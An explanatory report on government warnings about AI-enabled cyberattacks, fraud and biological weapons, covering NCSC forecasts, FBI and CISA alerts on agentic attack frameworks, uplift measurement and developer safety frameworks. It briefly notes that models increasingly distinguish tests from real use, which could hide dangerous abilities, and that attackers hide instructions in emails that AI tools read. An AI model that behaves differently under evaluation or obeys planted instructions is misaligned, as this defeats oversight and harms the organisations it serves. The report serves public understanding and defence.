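# Government warnings about AI-enabled threats and how AI developers respond

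## Who issues warnings, who responds, and how to read a warning

Government security agencies, police forces and financial authorities issue public warnings that people are using artificial intelligence (AI), or may soon use it, to do serious harm. Most of these warnings concern break-ins to computer systems, fraud, or the chance that an AI model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, respond by testing models for dangerous abilities, filtering requests, restricting who may use a model and sometimes delaying a release. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

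### The bodies that issue warnings

In the UK, the main source of warnings is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It publishes long-range assessments of the cyber threat as well as practical advice. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates cybercrime, issues alerts and collects victims' complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, defend their systems. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and the five countries' cyber agencies often publish joint advice.

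AI security institutes are newer government bodies that test AI models, sometimes before release, and study how to make them safer. The UK set up its institute in 2023, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* records an agreement among world leaders to link such institutes in an international network. Financial-crime authorities, such as the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, warn banks about signs of fraud, including forged identity documents and synthetic video.

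Agencies address most of these warnings to possible victims. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of AI-enabled attacks and directed its advice to organisations that run online applications and cloud services (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Governments approach developers in other ways. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, directs US agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer's safety measure is therefore seldom a direct reply to a particular warning, and readers have to compare the two themselves to see whether the measure addresses the threat.

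### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have often used "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". President Donald Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order applies to the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

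The new label, "superintelligence" (SI), covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence" (AI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which includes everything the US Code already counts as artificial intelligence, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An ordinary spam filter would qualify. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but an FBI reference to an "SI-enabled" attack does not imply that the attackers had one. Giella also found both "SI" and "AI" in the same State Department and Department of Energy pages. The order asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, so the two terms may later differ in meaning.

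### Four kinds of warning

Warnings differ in what they can prove. A warning may be an intelligence forecast, an alert about ongoing attacks, a count of reported crimes, or a test of what a model can do.

An intelligence forecast can establish what well-informed analysts expected on a certain date and how likely they thought it was. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence and have to take some of the reasoning on trust. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* reduce this problem a little by telling analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on available information from those that rely only on assumptions. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for UK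 analysts.) Forecasts about AI also age quickly, and the NCSC wrote that technical surprise was likely.

Alerts describe current threats. In its December 2026 alert, the FBI wrote that "malicious cyber actors have conducted SI-enabled campaigns" since at least October, against targets that included government and law enforcement. If the FBI is right, such attacks do occur, but the alert shows little about their number or effect. Skinner notes that the FBI named no targeted agency or culprit and announced no arrests. An alert on its own also cannot show that attacks are more common than a year earlier, or that they would have failed without AI. An FBI alert from November was more specific. It named an automated hacking tool, ARTEX, and listed the industries in which attackers had used it since August. Defenders can act on that kind of detail, though it still doesn't show how often attacks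 occur.

Numbers come from counts of reported crimes, such as the complaints that victims file with IC3. These counts can show how many people reported a crime and how much money they said they lost, but they leave out everyone who did not report. They are also a poor guide to AI's role, because the victim of a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic. A rising total may reflect more crime, more reporting, or a new category on the complaint form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, concluded that scams, blackmail and similar misuse of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

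Researchers can test a model's abilities without waiting for a crime, by giving it a task under controlled conditions and recording how well it does. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. That result shows what the agent can do, but not whether criminals have the same model, can get past its safeguards and can turn a flaw into a successful break-in. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did before, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. Some test results are inconclusive. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it is a much weaker finding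 than a demonstration that the models would help.

The evidence behind warnings varies by threat. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many recorded incidents. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure and relies mainly on capability tests and expert assessments. Readers can therefore expect case numbers in warnings about fraud but not in warnings about biological weapons. They can infer little from a missing case count about how bad a rare event would be, but without one the argument depends on the quality of the tests.

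### The UK probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in a fixed set of phrases, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across the UK intelligence community now use an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

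| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use the phrase without the number because most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as "83%" would suggest a precision that they lack. The yardstick also discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but do not commit the analyst to one. Several phrases are stronger or weaker than they sound. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds. "Unlikely", the NCSC's term for fully automated advanced cyberattacks by 2027, means a chance of roughly one in four to one in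 three.

In May 2025, for example, the NCSC judged that the spread of AI-enabled cyber tools would "highly likely" give a wider range of state and non-state groups the ability to break into systems with AI's help. On the yardstick, that phrase means a probability of 80% to 90%. If the agency made twenty separate forecasts with the same phrase and its analysts were well calibrated, about sixteen to eighteen should come true, so two or three misses would not mean the analysts had judged badly.

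The percentage applies only to the NCSC's statement as worded. It is the chance that the range of capable groups widens at all, even slightly. It does not mean that attacks will rise by 80% to 90%, or that a given company has that chance of a break-in.

A warning's probability can also depend on a condition. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced threat actors (people, criminal groups or state bodies that carry out or plan attacks) by 2027, assuming defences lagged or stayed the same. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that this assumption holds, and takes "realistic possibility" to mean 40% to 50%, the chance that it holds and systems become more vulnerable is 24% to 30% (0.6 × 0.4 to 0.6 × 0.5). The overall probability also includes the chance that defences improve but systems become more vulnerable anyway.

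UK analysts can give a confidence rating of high, moderate or low alongside a probability. The rating reflects how solid the sources are, how rigorous the analysis is, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A "highly likely" judgement with low confidence could change a lot after one new report. The public version of the NCSC's forecast gives probabilities without confidence ratings, so outsiders have less idea how firmly the agency held each view. The percentages apply only to UK assessments, so "likely" may mean a different range when an American agency or an AI company uses it.

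### Misuse and uplift

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI model. A criminal who clones a voice to deceive a bank misuses a model. If a model invents a drug dose and a well-meaning nurse relies on it, the harm comes from the model's error. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between "malicious use" and "malfunctions". The two need different remedies, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors but may also be more useful to a criminal.

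Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. If 30 out of 100 people complete a task with a model's help, and 25 out of 100 similar people complete it with a search engine and textbooks, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Looking only at the 30% would mean crediting the model with 25 successes that would have happened anyway. A model might also raise the success rate a great deal using only public information, by finding the right passage and explaining it to someone who would otherwise have given up. Measuring uplift captures that effect, while checking whether each answer is already online would miss it.

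How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on the baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group may use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, which counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". These baselines can give different results for the same model. If public tools include last year's AI models, each new release may add only a little, even as the total help available to an attacker grows. A fixed baseline captures the total but is less useful for judging what withholding one more model would achieve.

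Fair comparisons are also hard to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that people in the group without AI may use a commercial chatbot at home after hours, which would improve their results and make the measured uplift too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison condition instead of using the loose label "human uplift study". Agencies are often less exact. For example, the NCSC's forecast that AI tools will "uplift (from a low base)" novice criminals is an expert judgement without a measured baseline.

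### How developers came to publish safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed after the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.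 Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, while its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes them as voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking them.

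## Cyberattacks: what agencies predicted and what they have seen

The NCSC has published three forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. In autumn 2026, British, American and Canadian agencies began to report break-ins in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take a series of actions with little supervision.) Readers can use these reports to check the first two forecasts, but only roughly, because the agencies have published few numbers.

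### The NCSC's three forecasts

The first forecast was the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered roughly two years. The agency expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Language models could already write phishing emails (fake messages used to steal passwords or deliver malicious software) without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal them as fake. The NCSC also expected AI to help attackers research their targets and identify the most valuable files to steal.

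The NCSC estimated how much AI would help different groups of attackers. It expected novice criminals and hacktivists to gain a great deal in social engineering, though from a low base, and nothing in "lateral movement", the stage in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others inside a network. It expected even the most capable states to gain little in lateral movement, but saw a realistic possibility that AI would help them write malware. The agency thought that a lack of good training data, expertise and money would keep most attackers from more sophisticated uses of AI, and it assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

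In May 2025 the NCSC shifted its emphasis from deceiving people to finding flaws in software. It judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI that helps attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them. It was especially concerned about two kinds of flaws. The first is known flaws, which have a fix that many organisations are slow to install. Attackers were already exploiting some of these within days of their disclosure. The second is zero-days, which have no fix available. The NCSC expected AI to help skilled attackers find more of them.

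The third forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. In the same month, the agency launched its Annual Review with a more specific prediction than any it had made before. It thought attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data or threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. The agency also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, and thought China was probably the best equipped to mount an AI-powered attack on infrastructure (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

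The table sets the main judgements side by side.

| Subject | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks overall | More attacks with greater impact: almost certain | More frequent and intense threats: almost certain | Greater speed, scale and efficiency: highly likely |
| Ransomware | AI adds to the global threat: likely | No separate judgement | AI-powered malware in an attack on UK critical infrastructure: highly likely |
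| Known flaws | Harder to fix flaws before attackers use them: highly likely | More attacks on systems without security fixes: almost certain | Attackers use AI to exploit flaws in old technology at scale: likely (June speech) |
| Advanced attacks | Only well-resourced attackers make sophisticated use of AI: highly likely | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks: unlikely | China and Russia use AI routinely |

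The 2026 entry on attacks overall comes from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the Annual Review. The entry on old technology comes from a June speech by the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. (RUSI is a British defence and security think tank.)

"Highly likely" in the first row is weaker than the earlier "almost certain", but the agency had not necessarily become less worried, because the three statements describe different things. The ransomware prediction is easier to check than the others because a single attack could fulfil it. Investigators would still need to establish that the malware was "AI-powered", which could cover both malware that a person wrote with AI's help and malware that queries a model while it runs.

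### How the first two forecasts held up

The NCSC's central judgement in 2024, that AI would bring more attacks with greater impact, is hard to test because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without AI. The NCSC suggested that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would itself indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively, but more criminals or more neglected software could produce the same rise. By May 2025 the NCSC considered it almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research victims, look for flaws, deceive staff, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. This fits the 2024 forecast, but the NCSC made both judgements and published no cases to support the second.

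The NCSC's 2024 estimates for unskilled attackers were out of date within a year of the forecast's end. The agency had expected novices to gain mainly in phishing and information gathering, though it saw a realistic possibility that expertise, money and data would matter less as better models spread. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) described software that lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

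The NCSC was partly right about how the tools would reach criminals. In 2024 the agency was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. But the software in the FBI's alert began as a free, open-source program that its developer said was for authorised security tests, though a paid version also appeared. The NCSC's 2025 forecast came closer. It expected most groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to turn AI-enabled security-testing products into services for others.

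Two more judgements from 2025 look correct so far. The NCSC thought it highly likely that a wider range of groups would gain AI-enabled tools for breaking into systems, and the FBI has since described both criminals and state-backed groups using them. The NCSC also thought that AI would improve existing methods instead of creating new kinds of attack. The US agency CISA reached the same conclusion in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), based on incidents it had responded to, in which attackers' tactics and the flaws they targeted had not changed.

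The prediction most in doubt is the NCSC's judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. The FBI says the new software needs little human involvement once someone has set the objective. But the NCSC's prediction covers only attacks that are both advanced and fully automated from start to finish. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the software. Most of the attacks that agencies have described also exploit basic weaknesses. The prediction therefore still stands, though by a smaller margin than the NCSC probably expected.

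### The Five Eyes statement: "months, not years"

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement on 22 June 2026, between the NCSC's second and third forecasts. They predicted that frontier AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Six officials signed the statement, including two from the United States, where the National Security Agency and CISA share responsibility for cyber defence.

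The statement is a call to action addressed to company boards and executives, and it is less precise than an NCSC forecast. It gives no probability, number of months or definition of a transformation, so a reader in 2027 could not easily prove it wrong. The phrase "months, not years" also appears in a more modest claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. The NCSC's experience supports this claim. Its 2024 estimates for novices went out of date in less than three years, and it issued three forecasts in that time.

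The attacks that followed only partly support the larger claim. They began to increase about three months after the statement, which fits the predicted timing. However, the leaders had written about frontier models, while the attackers the FBI later studied mostly used cheaper models against weaknesses that had existed for years. Ordinary models and better software for directing them may explain much of the increase.

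The leaders advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes faster, replace unsupported technology, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. The month before, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI helped skilled people find hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Attackers also learn that a flaw exists when its fix is published, so an organisation that installs updates slowly could be worse off than before.

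### What agencies reported in late 2026

The alerts of November and December 2026 concern what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a security test or an attack. The software works equally well for "red teams", which companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and for attackers who have no permission.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on the NCSC's website (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), found "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, with reports from organisations in several sectors (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The post dated the start of the problem to September. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold that they or their agents could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven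 Attacks*).

In the United States, the FBI described one framework in detail on 13 November. It widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Between those dates, CISA announced that it had responded to "numerous" incidents.

| Agency and date | Reported | Not reported | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | Attacks since August in ten industries; data stolen from about 67,000 people in South Korea | Total number of break-ins | Protect internet-facing applications, cloud systems and links to suppliers |
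| NCSC, 24 November | A marked rise since September, across several sectors | Number of incidents or size of the rise | Follow established security practice |
| CISA, 30 November | "Numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators | Number of incidents or victims | Expose fewer systems, install fixes, strengthen logins, rehearse responses |
| FBI, 5 December | Attacks since at least October on government, law enforcement and other sectors | Victims, number of incidents, culprits | Contain attacks automatically; require human approval for payments |

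Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. "Numerous" could mean ten incidents or several hundred. Greig also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but the list does not show that AI played a part in each case. Skinner notes that officials blamed most of the autumn's widespread technology outages on technical faults.

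PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reported that US officials believe China-affiliated hackers using AI were most likely behind two of the breaches, those at the CIA and the FBI. The FBI's own alert, issued separately, named no victim. Agencies have reasons to withhold names, because a named victim may attract more attackers and an investigation may still be under way. But without names, outsiders cannot check how much AI contributed.

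The first version of the FBI's November alert described a compromise of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version in which the same incident had "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. The later version is the better one to quote because attempted sign-ins may fail, so it describes much less confirmed harm.

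The number of attackers is also uncertain. The FBI cited research that found more than 1,600 control panels for one framework visible on the internet in early November, and believed the true number was probably much higher. A later count, which ThreatRoundup attributes to The Hacker News, reached 8,427. About 90% of those panels first appeared after the developer withdrew the original program on 8 October, so the withdrawal did not stop the software from spreading. Neither figure shows how many criminals use the framework, because researchers and legitimate red teams run it too, and one attacker may run several copies.

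The clearest evidence of attackers' speed comes from the FBI, which found that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator privileges in under three hours. Greig reports that Canadian officials gave the same figure for incidents involving cloud systems, but the two agencies may be describing the same cases, so the second figure may not independently confirm the first. Both agencies were describing only some incidents, so the figures don't show what is typical.

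The agencies' advice overlaps heavily, and most of it would have been sound before anyone used AI to attack a network. The main new advice is to respond faster. The FBI recommends that organisations let their systems automatically cancel stolen login details and isolate affected machines, and have staff review the action afterwards. A security team that investigates the next morning would be too late to stop a break-in that takes three hours. The FBI also wants companies whose AI tools read emails or other outside material to require a person's approval before those tools make payments or change records, because attackers can hide instructions in that material.

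The FBI followed its first alert with a campaign called Countershift. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes it as a 90-day effort to help organisations defend themselves against fast intrusions. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel presented the campaign's six steps on 1 December and said the bureau also wanted victims to report incidents sooner. If the campaign works, reports will rise even if attacks do not, which will make figures for early 2027 harder to interpret.

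### What technology companies reported

Large technology companies can see attacks on their own customers and sometimes name the groups responsible. In November 2026 several linked agentic frameworks to China. Microsoft found evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups had begun to use one, Greig reports, while Google had seen another in break-ins at US aerospace companies. These accounts suggest that the software is useful to more than amateurs, a question the government alerts leave open. State-backed groups already have skilled staff, so they presumably use it to save time or to attack more targets.

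*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described a wider range of aims among several China-linked groups. One campaign stole customers' credentials for AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more credentials. Another used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Moses concluded that such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

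A separate Amazon report comes closest to showing a new ability. Chinese hackers allegedly used a framework to discover a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, while breaking into several universities in Asia. Finding such a flaw takes more skill than exploiting a known one, so a confirmed case would be better evidence of advanced AI-enabled attacks than any number of break-ins through forgotten passwords. But Greig presents the discovery as an allegation, and one case would not show that the software can find such flaws reliably.

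Company reports have their own biases. Each firm sees only the part of the internet it runs or protects, and most sell security services, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Outsiders can also only partly examine the evidence for the attribution to China. Several competing companies describe similar activity, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an error, but their reports don't establish how much of this activity there is in total.

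Security firms that help victims after a break-in told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches in November 2026 than in November 2025, according to Greig. This is a rough guide to the trend, because the figure includes breaches without AI and victims may have sought professional help more often after weeks of alarming news.

### Which AI models attackers used

An agentic framework usually has no AI model of its own. It sends requests to whichever model the user has connected, so the attacker's choice of model determines which safeguards apply. The FBI named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the models that one framework can use. But when investigators examined copies controlled by attackers, Chinese models were the most common, led by a family of models from DeepSeek. The FBI said attackers used the models because they were capable enough, cost little, and had no visible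 safeguards against this use.

Britain's NCSC similarly linked the low cost of attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin. An API is the connection through which a program sends requests to a model and receives answers. Illegal resellers sell access to someone else's model without the developer's permission. Amazon's case of stolen credentials shows one way attackers can get such access.

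These two routes limit what a frontier developer can do. If attackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no company can filter their requests or close their account. If they buy access to a commercial model from a reseller, the model's developer can still detect suspicious requests and ban the account, but may see only the reseller or the customer whose credentials were stolen. After a ban, the attackers can buy access again.

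The FBI's category of "open-source or Chinese-origin models" may also combine attackers who run a model themselves with attackers who use a service that its developer hosts and could police. The published evidence does not show how many do each, but it suggests that stricter safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have stopped only some of the attacks in autumn 2026. Those safeguards would matter more for attacks that need abilities cheaper models lack.

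### Did attacks really increase?

On 3 November, officials said software companies were finding and fixing many more flaws than before. Horne mentioned single updates that repaired hundreds of flaws, and more than a thousand fixes in one month for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But Martin reported that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the rise began in September, it seems odd that experts had not noticed it by 3 November.

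One explanation is that the two statements measure different things. The first compares newly discovered flaws with attacks that exploit flaws, while the second concerns attacks that use AI, whatever weakness they exploit. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new, and its examples included a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. An attacker who finds a forgotten key does not need a newly discovered software flaw, so AI-assisted attacks could increase sharply even if attackers exploited new flaws about as often as before.

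Timing may also have contributed, because the NCSC's Annual Review covers the year to 31 August 2026 and so ends just before the rise began. Victims take time to discover and report a break-in, and investigators take longer to establish that an AI agent was involved. Publicity about the frameworks in October and November probably helped organisations recognise attacks they would earlier have attributed to a human intruder, which may account for some of the increase.

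AI-assisted attacks could also increase while the total number of attacks stayed flat, if criminals who used to work by hand switched to AI agents. An NCSC figure could serve as a partial baseline. British critical infrastructure faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, or about 40 a month, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Horne did not attribute those attacks to AI. A comparable figure for the autumn, with the share that involved AI agents, would be much more informative than the phrase "marked rise".

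The increase is probably real. The NCSC and CISA had dealt with incidents directly, the companies saw similar activity, and the incident-response firms reported more breaches of all kinds. The size of the increase is still unknown, as is the share that would have happened without AI.

### More speed without new capability

The NCSC and the FBI seem to disagree about how much has changed. British officials have stressed that AI agents use common security tools, which provide "no new capability" to a typical attacker. An FBI alert, by contrast, describes "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks" ("SI" is the US government's new label for AI). Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the alert extended the FBI's warning from one framework to the whole class of such frameworks.

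The two descriptions are compatible because the FBI is describing who does the work, while the NCSC is describing what the work can achieve. Automation may make attacks faster and more numerous without making new kinds of attack possible. CISA makes both points, saying that the frameworks leave attackers' tactics unchanged but let them reach more organisations and try more kinds of routes into each.

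An agency can be alarmed by attacks that use no new technique, because scale alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a criminal working by hand attacks five organisations a month and breaks into one in ten of them, an average of one break-in every two months. With AI agents, the same criminal attacks 200 organisations a month. Even if the success rate halves to one in twenty, that is ten break-ins a month, twenty times as many as before.

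"No new capability" refers to the ordinary tools that the agents operate. According to Martin, the NCSC's staff wrote in the same post that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little. The uplift is larger for novices, who may gain abilities they lacked, than for skilled attackers, who could already do everything that such a framework does.

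On 1 December, within a week of its "no new capability" post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are compatible because the earlier one dealt with frameworks that criminals were already using, often with cheap models, while the later one concerns the progress of frontier models and the attacks that stronger models may soon make possible. The agency believes this progress has changed the risk for every organisation.

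For now, the frameworks make so many attempts in so short a time that defenders can easily detect them. The FBI agrees that they may set off alarms, but warns that an attack can finish before anyone coordinates a response. The NCSC also cautions that future versions may be quieter. If that happens, advice that relies on spotting bursts of activity will be less useful.

### Why the NCSC still favours defenders

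Despite these warnings, the NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or operate the systems under attack. They can install sensors to monitor activity, change how the systems work, and decide what behaviour is acceptable. An intruder has to learn about the network from outside and can lose all progress if the defender changes it. AI could strengthen each of the defenders' abilities, for example by searching a company's own software for flaws before an attacker does.

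According to Martin, the agency says the advantage "is not a given" and that defenders need clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption to realise it. Those conditions are demanding, since the attacks of autumn 2026 succeeded largely where organisations had not taken basic precautions. Owning its systems gives an organisation little advantage if it does not know which of them are exposed to the internet.

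David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC and co-author of the November post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records may do as much harm as an intruder. According to the official summary in NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, too, attackers benefit in the near term, while defence may improve later.

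The British government is spending money to shorten that interval. In a trial called Project DROMOS, it used frontier AI systems to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The trial began as a four-week pilot and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical, after the government extended it to live systems. A new £70 million centre will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC will provide the platform and threat information, and that security companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

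DROMOS is early evidence that AI can find weaknesses for defenders, but someone must still confirm that each one is real and fix it without breaking anything else. There is no evidence yet that Cyber Shield can stop attacks at a national scale.

Access may be the hardest condition to meet. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance, at most about 5%, that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. It thought a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. Defenders could then have the advantage overall, even as a small council or clinic with old software became easier to attack.

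Whitehouse has argued that the obstacle is more commercial than technical, because companies know how to build secure products but the market does not reward them enough for doing so. The British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability would put more of the cost of breaches on the companies that can fix a flaw for all their customers at once.

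## Biological and chemical weapons: what is feared and what trials have found

Warnings about AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons rest on tests and inference, because there is no record of such attacks comparable to that for cyberattacks. Test results are mixed. Models answer hard biology questions better than many specialists, but in a large laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than those with only the internet.

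### What governments and experts warn of

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave his annual speech on 13 October 2026. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens (disease-causing organisms), according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He added that this had not yet happened, as CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports. But he said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

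MI5 now hosts an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to complete one common genetic design task from start to finish. It cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

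The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that general-purpose models can write laboratory instructions, help with failed experiments and answer technical questions, all of which could make a weapon easier to produce. But it describes the effect on real-world risk as substantially uncertain, because producing such weapons involves practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

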